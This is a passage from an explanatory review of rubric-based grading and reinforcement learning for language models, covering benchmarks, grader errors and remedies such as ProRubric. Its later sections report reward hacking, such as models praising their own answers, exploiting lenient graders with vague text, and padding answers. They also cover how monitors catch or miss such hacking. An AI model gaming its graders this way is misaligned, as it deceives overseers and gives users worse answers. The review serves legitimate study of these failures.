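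The paper defines a category's failure rate as its share of all the failures in a task, so these rates don't show that the systems were worst at those two things. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria on implicit requirements and 5 on clear writing, and a report fails 40% of each. It fails 8 of the first and 2 of the second, so implicit requirements account for 80% of the failures even though the report is equally weak on both. Implicit requirements are one of the largest categories in ResearchRubrics, so they would produce many failures even if systems were no worse at them. The measure shows developers where most failures are, but the percentage of criteria failed within each category would be a better guide to weakness.

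Most failures on implicit requirements involved optional criteria, while failures on synthesis more often involved mandatory ones, so the synthesis failures were probably more serious.

ProfBench groups its results by field. The table shows two of the models.

| Model | Physics | Chemistry | Finance | Consulting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49.3% | 70.6% | 63.7% | 80.0% | 65.9% |
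| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.1% | 55.3% | 45.5% | 69.4% | 54.9% |

GPT-5 looks weak at physics, but the physics tasks may simply be harder, or their rubrics stricter. Comparing two models on the same criteria avoids this problem. GPT-5 beat GPT-OSS-120B by 18 points in finance and by almost nothing in physics, so physics is where paying for the stronger model would have helped least. (GPT-OSS-120B also did the grading, which might have helped it slightly.)

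Wang and colleagues also divide the criteria into extraction (finding the right information), reasoning and style. To see how much the models relied on the documents supplied with each task, they took the documents away. OpenAI's o3 dropped from 60.4% to 43.3% on extraction and from 61.8% to 54.8% on reasoning, while its style score barely changed. The pattern was the same for o4-mini. Scores fell most on extraction, which should depend most on the documents, and this is good evidence that the categories measure different things.

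### Rubrics for code

Software is useful for checking rubrics because developers can compare a rubric score with the results of running the code. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) made this comparison at Scale AI on 500 bug-fixing problems in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the existing code and wrote a rubric. GPT-5 then used the rubric to grade proposed fixes without running them.

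The rubric scores tracked the test results well. A random patch that passed the tests scored higher than a random patch that failed about 89% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 patches written by Qwen3-32B, a small model, solved 40.6% of the problems, compared with 37.1% when choosing by a model's single overall judgement of each patch and 22.6% when choosing at random.

Much of that advantage came from the rubric writer exploring the code. When the writer saw only the problem description, the result fell by 4 points, to about the level of the single judgement. With patches from a second model, the result fell by only 1.4 points and stayed above the single judgement.

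Raghavendra and colleagues note in a summary of the work that a test shows whether a patch fails but not why. Their rubrics have four groups of criteria: the size and location of the edits, the requirements of the task, integrity (for instance, not disabling tests), and whether the code will run properly. Failing patches did well on integrity and mostly lost points for editing the wrong things or missing requirements.

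The rubrics also flagged faults in patches that passed the tests, such as hiding a symptom without fixing its cause or ignoring unusual inputs. Among patches that passed but scored below 0.7, 54% of the failed criteria pointed to substantive problems like these. The other 46% were redundant, too strict about how to fix the bug, or in conflict with the task or its tests. GPT-5, which had also done the grading, sorted the criteria into these groups on 100 problems. A developer might reasonably treat a low score on a passing patch as a reason to review it again, but not as proof of a fault.

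### Explanations that may not be the real reasons

Rao and Callison-Burch's warning about graders' explanations has some experimental support. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) changed the labels that accompanied summaries and found that AI judges frequently made up reasons to fit the changed labels. Two changes to the judges' instructions and procedure reduced the problem. The study covers only summarization and gives no confidence intervals, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

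The wording of a criterion may also influence the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found signs in HealthBench and ResearchRubrics that the rubric text alone, without the answer, helps predict a grader's decision. Some of this may be because the wording shows how hard a criterion is to meet. For example, a criterion that asks for an obscure fact will usually go unmet. But a grader might also be guessing from the wording instead of checking the answer, and the study can't distinguish between the two. The safest way to dispute a verdict is to compare the criterion with the work itself, using the grader's explanation mainly to find the relevant passage.

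### Noise and overlap

The fewer criteria a group contains, the less reliable its score. Style makes up only 3% of ProfBench's criteria, or roughly 37 in the half of the benchmark that Wang and colleagues used for testing. Across 16 runs, the standard deviation of GPT-5's score was 1.1 points overall but 7.7 points for style. A 5-point difference in style between two single runs would therefore mean very little.

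Overlapping criteria can make one strength look like two. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) describes a benchmark with five broad criteria meant to measure different things. Across 210 attempts, the correlations between them ranged from 0.45 to 0.74, which suggests they measure only two or three things. The strongest correlation was between handling data properly and carrying out the work correctly, so a model that does well on both may have only one underlying strength.

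Related criteria can still be worth keeping apart. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives the example of code that compiles and code that passes its tests. Passing the tests depends on compiling, but a developer would want to know which one failed. *Many Voices, One Reward* removes only exact duplicates from its model-written rubrics, partly because a point may matter if several simulated experts ask for something similar. That is a reasonable argument for giving the point more weight, but keeping near-duplicates makes a profile harder to read.

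Scores can also move together because stronger models tend to be better at everything. In ProfBench, ranking models by score in any one field gives nearly the same order as ranking them by overall score, with correlations from 0.79 to 0.91. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a test without rubrics, using 29 models' answers to the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard academic benchmark. One general factor dominated the results, and the subject labels explained very little. The paper concludes that the subject scores don't justify claims about separate abilities.

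The grader can add to the overlap if its overall impression of an answer affects every verdict. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), AI judges and trained human raters scored several traits of the same student essays. On both sets of essays, one of the two human raters showed at least as much of this halo effect as any AI judge. So AI graders may be no worse than people in this respect, although these judges scored on a scale instead of giving yes-or-no verdicts.

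### Qualities that no criterion names

Readers of a rubric can see what it leaves out. Wang and colleagues say that ProfBench doesn't measure creativity because it is hard to judge objectively, and that they asked experts for tasks that don't require it. A critic can therefore object that a good consultant needs creativity. A win rate might reflect creativity, since human judges may reward it, but readers couldn't tell from the number whether it did.

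ProfBench has no category for originality, so a model with none at all would show no weakness in its results. Someone who sees only the scores could easily miss this gap. Similarly, when criteria mostly reward including things, readers can learn little from the results about what an answer should have left out. Chen and colleagues argue that a rubric can make this worse, since telling graders what to look for also gives them permission to ignore everything else.

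Agreement between graders doesn't show that a rubric measures the right thing. Christodoulou and Wheadon give the example of a ten-word spelling test. Markers would agree almost perfectly on the scores, and each pupil could see exactly which words were wrong, but the test would reveal very little about how well the pupils write.

### From the score to the model

Verdicts on each criterion show why an answer got its score, but not why the model wrote that answer. Grok-4's score of 0.16 on international tax law shows that its answers lacked what the criteria required. The model might have lacked the legal knowledge, or it might have had the knowledge but given less detail than the client wanted. More training on tax law would help only in the first case.

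*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out conditions for treating a score as evidence of a particular ability. Results from different tests of that ability should be similar, and they should agree more closely with each other than with results from tests of other abilities. A single cluster in one benchmark can't meet that standard, however far apart two models score on it.

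Researchers sometimes claim more than their results support. Sharma and colleagues found that three research systems failed in similar ways, and concluded that current AI has "fundamental architectural limitations". But some similarity was inevitable, because their measure depends on how many criteria each category contains and all three systems faced the same rubrics. Training on similar data could also produce shared weaknesses, even without an architectural limit.

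Raghavendra and colleagues take the good integrity scores of failing patches to mean that the models are "genuinely trying and falling short". The scores show that the patches rarely disabled tests or took similar shortcuts, but a model that looked for a shortcut and didn't find one could get the same score.

Experiments on the model can narrow down the explanations. Wang and colleagues changed one thing o3 relied on, by taking away its documents, and saw which scores fell. That is better evidence about o3 than any list of its failures, though it doesn't show how o3 uses the documents when it has them.

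## Winning credit for criteria that were not met

When a grader wrongly passes an answer in a benchmark, one score is slightly too high. If the same mistake happens during training, the model learns to write more answers like that one, so the grader makes the mistake more often. This can happen even with a sound rubric.

### Answers that praise themselves

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), an early report from Meta, describes training Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, with another language model grading its answers. Maverick began adding sentences like "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", which were useless to the person asking but misled the grader into giving higher scores.

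The researchers responded by adding two criteria to every rubric. The first required the answer to be clean, without oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the second required it to be complete, with no cut-off last sentence. Because they used all-or-nothing scoring, an answer could lose its whole reward for self-praise. With additive scoring, it would have lost only the weight of one criterion, and the model might still have gained more from the self-praise than it lost.

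He and colleagues report that the two criteria solved the problem, but they judged this by reading answers and give no figures. In their published example, a teacher asks for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. The model trained with the extra criteria wrote five jokes. The model trained without them added notes explaining which requirements the jokes met, and more than once it revised one joke and printed the whole set again.

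They also trained the grader on verdicts from human experts, which raised its agreement with experts from an F1 of 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini. They again show the effect on hacking with an example, a dragon-themed party invitation that could contain only five exclamation marks. The model trained with the original grader wrote the invitation, counted its exclamation marks and then rewrote it repeatedly, while the model trained with the improved grader wrote it once.

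Wang and colleagues (not the group behind ProfBench) list length bias, self-praise and a flattering tone among the failures that other developers have reported. Developers can add a criterion to deal with each of these, but only after someone has noticed it. *RubricArmor* describes a more general remedy, *Rubric Dropout*, which leaves out some criteria at random at every training step.

Self-praise was still appearing in late 2026. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model's answers increasingly included claims during training that they satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation that the task required. To measure the effect, the researchers searched for phrases that claimed correctness and had another model, Qwen3-32B, regrade those answers. It had to quote text supporting each verdict and give no credit for a claim of success alone. After 600 training steps, all eight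 answers received full rubric credit on 41.2% of prompts. Some of them may have deserved it, but when every answer gets full marks, the scores provide no signal for training the model to prefer the better ones.

### Measuring false credit

These reports show that hacking happens but not how much of a model's improvement it explains. To measure that, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics.

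In each field they trained the model once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. They checked both graders against the majority verdict of three reference graders, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from different companies and took no part in the training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit on 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B.

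The researchers saved a copy of the model every 25 training steps and tested each copy on the same 300 prompts. They then looked only at new credit, meaning criteria that the training grader marked as met for the current copy but not for the previous one. Their exploitation rate is the share of this credit that all three reference graders reject:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

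Suppose the model writes a memo about the office lease at two points in its training.

| Criterion (invented) | Weight | Training grader, earlier memo | Training grader, later memo | Reference graders that accept the later memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The memo states that leaving early requires six months' written notice | 5 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| The memo gives the fee for leaving early as $18,000 | 3 | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 |
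| The memo recommends either leaving or staying | 2 | Not met | Met | 1 of 3 |
| The memo compares the cost of leaving with the cost of staying | 4 | Met | Met | 0 of 3 |

The training grader newly credits the first three criteria, which are together worth 10 points. All three reference graders reject the credit for the notice period, which is worth 5, so the exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%. The recommendation doesn't count as false credit because one reference grader accepts it. The cost comparison doesn't count either, because the training grader had already credited it in the earlier memo.

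With the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

The rise in the exploitation rate is more informative than its level. A model's answers vary a little each time, so some criteria will switch from "not met" to "met" even without training, and some of those verdicts will be wrong. A rate of 20% therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of what the model learned was hacking. But chance variation alone doesn't easily explain why the rate climbed with one grader and stayed flat with the other.

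The model did improve at first, even with the weak grader. The reference graders' average score for its medical answers went from 0.25 to 0.38 in about 250 steps, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising. On HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded, the model went from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200 and then back to 27.7%, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong grader reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. So on these measures, the weak grader's errors mostly wasted the second half of the training and didn't undo the first. (Judges who compared the answers without a rubric were much less favourable.)

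Larger models had the same problem. Versions with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak grader, also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points, though they earned higher scores from the reference graders. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs.

### Three kinds of grader error

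Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of false credit from the four main runs. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the graders' explanations and wrote a sentence on why the training grader had made the mistake. The researchers grouped these sentences into three kinds of error, and a smaller model assigned each case to one of them.

The most common kind, at 36.0%, was accepting part of a compound criterion. For example, the grader might pass a memo that gives only the notice period when the criterion requires both the notice period and the fee, or an answer that lists two symptoms when the criterion requires three. The grader made these mistakes even though it had explicit instructions to fail a criterion if any required part was missing.

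Another 34.6% came from the grader reading in content that the answer never stated. Suppose a criterion requires a memo to explain why the firm should give notice now, and the memo recommends doing so without giving a reason. The grader can easily guess that waiting would mean paying more rent, and gives credit as if the memo had said so.

In the remaining 29.4%, the grader accepted something related in place of the precise claim. One criterion in the collection requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A careless grader might pass an answer that says only that "blood volume changes during pregnancy" because it is on the right topic.

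The weak grader gave false credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but both made nearly the same mix of errors, and that mix barely changed between fields or over the course of training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these errors reflect fundamental limits of grading with rubrics rather than the blind spots of one model. They may be right, but the same two models described and sorted every case, and all the rubrics came from one collection, so the method may partly explain the uniformity.

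Splitting compound criteria into atomic ones would remove many opportunities to give credit for half an answer. This is a stronger reason to use atomic criteria in training than in measurement. Splitting criteria would do little about the other two kinds of error, which a grader can make even when a criterion checks only one thing.

All three kinds reward vagueness. A model can win credit by writing vaguely, without flattering the grader or claiming success, so searching for telltale phrases would miss most cases.

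### A warning signal that needs no outside grader

Tracking the exploitation rate takes a lot of compute because three strong models must grade every answer. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that takes less, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the model in training. It measures how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble the ones it would write if it were given the rubric.

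At each checkpoint, the researchers show the model the rubric and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how likely the same model would have been to write those answers without the rubric. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes, so this requires no judgement of quality. For each answer,

gap = (average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (average log-probability per token with the rubric)

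The gap is normally negative because the answers are less likely without the rubric. In a hypothetical example, if each token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is ln 0.4 − ln 0.5, or about −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to about −0.11, because the model has become more likely to give the same answers without seeing the rubric.

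Within each of the four runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reference graders' score. The gap was closest to zero within 100 training steps of the reference score's peak. With the weak grader, the training score kept rising until the end of training or close to it, so it didn't help in deciding when to stop.

The signal works because the model writes good answers when it can see the rubric. In medicine, the reference graders gave the untrained model's answers an average of 0.75 when it had the rubric, while the model trained with the weak grader never got above 0.38 without it. So the untrained model could already meet most of the criteria when shown them, and much of what it had to learn was which points to include without being told.

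The gap shows when a model has stopped getting closer to its rubric-guided answers, but not which criteria it is exploiting. If the rubric rewards the wrong things, the gap could also keep shrinking while the answers get worse. And stopping when the gap is smallest may not improve results much. In the medical runs with three sizes of model, it would have given reference scores at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below when stopping at the highest training score.

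### Whether a better grader is always worth paying for

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* that developers do not necessarily need to train with the most accurate grader they can afford. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks from HealthBench and PRBench, using 12 graders selected from 52 candidates. Three strong reference models scored the results.

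Graders that agreed more with the reference models did not always train better models. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the references more than Grok 4.20 did, but on a mix of hard and easier HealthBench tasks, the model trained with GPT-OSS-20B as the grader scored 0.37, while the one trained with Grok scored 0.46. A model trained with Gemma 4 26B scored 0.45. Grading 1,000 tasks with Gemma cost about $0.45, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6.

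Very weak graders could still do harm. LFM2 24B had an F1 of only 0.54 against the references on hard medical tasks, and the smallest model trained with it as the grader finished well below its untrained score. But a higher F1 did not guarantee good results. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76 on those tasks. Training with Gemma went well, while the 8-billion-parameter model graded by Qwen3 8B, in effect a copy of itself, finished below its untrained score.

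This doesn't contradict the results from Mahmoud and colleagues, because a cheap grader isn't necessarily weak. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer small models may be better graders. The kind of error probably matters as well as the number, since a model can learn to exploit consistent leniency but not random errors. Plesner and colleagues did not test which errors caused the failures. They also measured agreement on a fixed set of answers, which can't show how well a grader performs once a model starts adapting to it.

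### Planting a bias to see whether a model finds it

To study one error at a time, Wang and colleagues built a training environment called CHERRL, in which they decide what the grader gets wrong. One copy of the model Qwen3.5-27B grades each answer against its rubric, which gives a clean score. Another checks whether the answer has a particular irrelevant feature and, if so, awards a bonus:

training score = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the feature, otherwise 0)

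The model in training, Qwen3-4B, learns from the combined score. The researchers also record the clean score, so they can see when the two diverge.

The researchers tried four features, which were certain words (such as "empower" in one set of tasks and "feel free" in the other), a warm, polite sign-off, self-praise, and a rigid format. They planted each separately in HealthBench and in VerInstruct, a set of tasks about following instructions, for a total of eight training runs. They dated the start of hacking to the step where both the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had passed set thresholds.

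| Tasks | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio early in training | Step when hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Polite tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Polite tone | | No hacking |
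| HealthBench | Rigid format | | No hacking |

The odds ratio helps explain the order. It is the odds that a successful answer contains the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does, measured over the first 60 steps. A ratio near 1 means the feature is about equally common in both, and a ratio well below 1 means it appears mostly in unsuccessful answers. Models generally took longer to find features with low ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training discourages these features along with the bad answers that contain them, while features that often appear in good answers spread with those answers. This pattern is plausible but not established, because it rests on only six runs. The researchers think the other two runs showed no hacking because the features were too rare in those tasks for the model to find.

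Once a model had found a feature, it usually began using it quickly. In every case except the rigid format, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points over the next 100 steps. The rigid format was harder to write. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for it directly, the model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger bonus made hacking start earlier but hardly changed how fast the format spread.

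Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage. The untrained model scored 42.8% on HealthBench. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4%, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1%. On a separate instruction-following test, the scores were 31.7%, 33.3% and 23.7%, in the same order. So a model that learns to game the grading can end up worse than an untrained one, and a short trial run might end before the problem appears.

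The planted biases are cruder than most real ones. A bonus of 0.5 is large when the clean score runs from 0 to 1, and the grader adds it every time. Real graders are less consistent, and their errors often affect only one criterion, as in the cases that Mahmoud and colleagues collected. CHERRL is a better guide to which habits spread than to how quickly they would spread in ordinary training.

### Detecting the start of hacking

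Wang and colleagues also used these runs to test an AI agent that looks for hacking in training logs. The agent has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and combined scores, but not the clean scores. It compares early answers with late ones and guesses what feature the model might be exploiting. It then counts how often that feature appears at different steps and narrows the search to the point where the count began to rise sharply.

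The agent, running on Qwen3.5-plus, found hacking in all six runs where it had occurred. Its estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the rigid format, which spread so gradually that its starting point depends heavily on the chosen thresholds. A general coding agent using the same model was off by 33 steps on average, so the search procedure itself seems to help. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 points in training, missed hacking in three of the six runs.

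The simpler monitor probably did badly because a single hacked answer often looks normal. A medical answer that ends with "feel free to ask" doesn't look suspicious until almost every answer starts ending that way halfway through training. Having the agent check a run cost about five cents, so developers could afford to do it routinely.

However, the researchers tested the agent only on the six runs with hacking, so the results don't show how often it would raise a false alarm on a run without hacking. The planted features were also easy to count once the agent had thought of them. Vague answers that a lenient grader passes would be much harder to spot, because the agent would have to judge whether each answer met its criteria.

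### When the reference graders are wrong too

All these measurements use a language model's verdict as the ground truth. If the reference graders make the same mistakes as the training grader, the measurements won't detect hacking that relies on those mistakes.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked their graders against medical and science experts, using about 3,200 verdicts in each field. The macro F1 scores, where 100 is perfect agreement, were as follows.

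| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training grader) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training grader) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (reference) | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (reference) | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (reference) | 80.9 | 81.3 |

The strong training grader agreed with the experts about as well as the reference graders did, so when all three reference graders rejected credit it had given, they were not necessarily right. Some of the 15% to 21% of new credit that they rejected in medicine may therefore have been deserved. The exploitation rates are a conservative lower bound, as Mahmoud and colleagues call them, only if unanimous rejections are nearly always correct. They call the rates conservative because credit is not counted as exploitation if even one reference grader accepts it. But the unanimous verdicts matched the experts no better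 than the individual ones, scoring 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science.

An F1 of about 80 is close to the level of agreement between pairs of experts on PRBench. But the reference graders agreed with each other on 95% to 97% of verdicts. These numbers aren't directly comparable because the measures and the answers differ, but they are what one would expect if models from different companies shared some habits of judgement that experts don't.

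The other two studies made smaller checks. For Plesner and colleagues, two experts reviewed 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts and found no errors, though the true error rate could still be around 5%. Two of the CHERRL researchers scored answers from 24 points in training, and their scores differed from the clean grader's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

It is fairly certain that a weak grader leads to more false credit, because GPT-4o-mini also did worse than the other graders when compared with human experts. The exact rates are much less certain, because Mahmoud and colleagues made that comparison on answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, neither of which had been trained against these graders. A more direct test would have physicians grade answers from late in the training runs, when the model has had the most chance to learn what the graders wrongly accept.

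## Meeting the criteria without solving the task

A model can also earn every point fairly and still write a worse answer if the rubric leaves out something important or lets small merits make up for a large failure.

### The same answers with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this on 500 medical prompts, using the model they had trained with their strong grader. Their three reference graders compared its answers with the untrained model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

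The same three models judged with and without the rubric, so differences in their medical knowledge can't explain the reversal. Their average ratings without the rubric show what changed.

| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
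| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model covered more ground and did worse on everything else, above all on concision. All three judges saw the same pattern.

A more accurate training grader still helped. The strong grader roughly halved the fall in overall quality in medicine compared with the weak one, and in science it reduced the fall from 1.65 points to 0.31. But even the science model trained with the strong grader won only 37.6% of comparisons against its untrained version.

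### What the criteria ask for

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics mostly rewarded the model for adding content. Presence criteria require an answer to include something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, while absence criteria require it to avoid something, such as a false claim or irrelevant advice. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from their medical rubrics, and presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria for specific facts alone accounted for about half. Absence criteria carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group.

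This imbalance is understandable because an expert can list the facts that belong in an answer about pregnancy but not every way the answer might mislead or ramble.

Training raised the share of presence criteria the model met, by weight, from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can meet many of these criteria with a stock sentence about seeing a doctor.

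The answers also nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When the researchers followed each prompt through training, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false hardly varied. So the model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. Meeting absence criteria had almost no relationship with length.

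These are only correlations, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, and two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither causes the other. The researchers also cite HealthBench, where absence criteria hold 22.5% of the weight. The same pattern appeared there in a weaker form, with the overall rating falling by only 0.24 points. But HealthBench's better balance can't explain the smaller fall, because the model had trained on the same rubrics as before and the judges who gave that rating saw no rubric. A likelier reason is that the model's answers to HealthBench prompts grew less, by a factor of 1.7. Testing the explanation properly would require changing the reward and training again.

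### Easy points for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) puts more of the blame on additive scoring. When a score is a sum, a model that gets the most important decision wrong can make up the points with advice nobody asked for. Telling a patient to drink plenty of water may earn as many points as deciding correctly whether they need an ambulance. Almost any language model can give the advice about water, but the ambulance decision takes medical judgement that a small model may lack. Training therefore does not particularly favour the harder task.

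The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, three times on medical rubrics from RubricHub, the collection that Mahmoud and colleagues used. They scored it on HealthBench in two ways. Rubric coverage uses the criteria written for each conversation and is the figure developers usually report. Appropriateness uses HealthBench's consensus criteria, a separate set of 34 that physicians agreed on and that was not used in training. One of these criteria, for example, is whether an answer makes an emergency referral clear.

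On average, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Judged by coverage alone, the training would have looked successful. Most of the fall in appropriateness came in the first 50 of 300 training steps. For a larger model, Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

One test prompt reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." Two consensus criteria apply to it. The first requires the answer to recommend care with enough urgency, without alarming the parent or burying the referral in text. The second requires it to ask for the missing details needed to tell whether this is an emergency, or to give advice for each likely situation. The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both. In another case, which was an emergency, it didn't mention calling 911 until 2,165 characters into its answer.

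The answer in that second case did include the referral, so it would meet a criterion that only requires mentioning it, even though a worried reader might stop reading before reaching it.

### The incentive before training

A developer can check for this problem without training a model. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, made one change at a time, and graded them again. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale of 0 to 100, under three ways of using the criteria. "Grouped" uses the original criteria, but each one counts only if the answer also meets all the others in its group. ProRubric is the paper's own method.

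| Change to the answer | Added up | Grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under additive scoring, an answer that drops its main recommendation and names one more relevant item scores about 6 points higher. Naming only the general topic earned nothing, so the model has to name a specific item, but it doesn't have to say anything useful about it.

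Deleting the key recommendation barely lowers the score in any column, including the one for the method designed to fix this. The untrained model probably fails most groups anyway, so its answers have little credit to lose. This test is easy enough to run on any rubric before training, but it catches only the faults that someone thinks to check for.

### Groups that count only as a whole

ProRubric's remedy is to stop paying for criteria one at a time. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding what the patient should do next. It rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, which names something that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. The grader then gives one verdict per group. If *W* is the total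 weight of the criteria in a group, ignoring any minus signs, and *G* is 1 if the answer meets all of them without triggering the failure clause and 0 otherwise, then

score = (sum of *W* × *G* over all groups) / (sum of *W* over all groups)

One training prompt comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its original rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points. ProRubric turns them into four groups: recognizing an emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20).

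If an answer meets every criterion except one worth 10 points in the emergency group, additive scoring gives it 223/233, or 96%. Under ProRubric it loses the whole group and gets (118 + 36 + 20)/233, or 75%. The deduction is about six times as large, but 75% is still a high score for an answer that may have failed to send an injured person to hospital. ProRubric still adds up points from different groups, so a model can make up for failing one group with points from the others.

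Grouping also rewards completing a group more than meeting scattered criteria. Suppose a group of three criteria carries 30 points, awarded only when all three are met, and the model meets each of the first two half the time, independently. Going from never meeting the third to always meeting it adds 30 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5 points on average. If the model already meets each of the first two 90% of the time, the same improvement adds 24.3 points. If the criteria were scored separately and summed, it would add the third criterion's own weight, say 10 points, in both cases.

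The failure clauses can be too strict. In the car accident example, the emergency group fails if the answer omits advice to avoid eating and drinking. That advice is sensible before possible surgery, but without it, even an answer that includes "go to the emergency department now" would lose all 59 points.

The next table compares the results for Qwen3-4B. The lengths are in characters.

| How the model was trained | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length |
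|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Criteria added up, with half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Criteria added up, with new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Criteria added up, plus one on appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Original criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
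| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, plus one criterion on appropriateness | 35.3 | 43.1 | 9,200 |

Training with ProRubric improved both appropriateness and coverage compared with additive scoring. Appropriateness rose by 10.8 points but was still far below the model's score of 54.1 before training. The ProRubric-trained model's answer to the parent of the feverish baby was half as long as the other model's and met both criteria.

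A much simpler method did just as well. The grader read the original checklist and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10, as in the best method in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Giving each ProRubric group partial credit made almost no difference, so the all-or-nothing rule isn't essential. In all the successful methods, the grader never scores a criterion entirely on its own.

Other researchers have found the same weakness in scores that add up criteria. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) describes answers that earn credit for one criterion while failing another that it depends on, and it uses a map of these dependencies to adjust the scores. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives an answer a content score of zero if it fails any essential criterion. That would close the gap that ProRubric leaves between groups, if the rubric's author has labelled the right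 criteria as essential.

### Where the harm did not appear

Scores fell much more in medicine than elsewhere. The researchers trained separate models for science, general dialogue and writing, and scored them all on four general criteria, such as whether an answer deals with the main request first and avoids repetition. With additive scoring, the average fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

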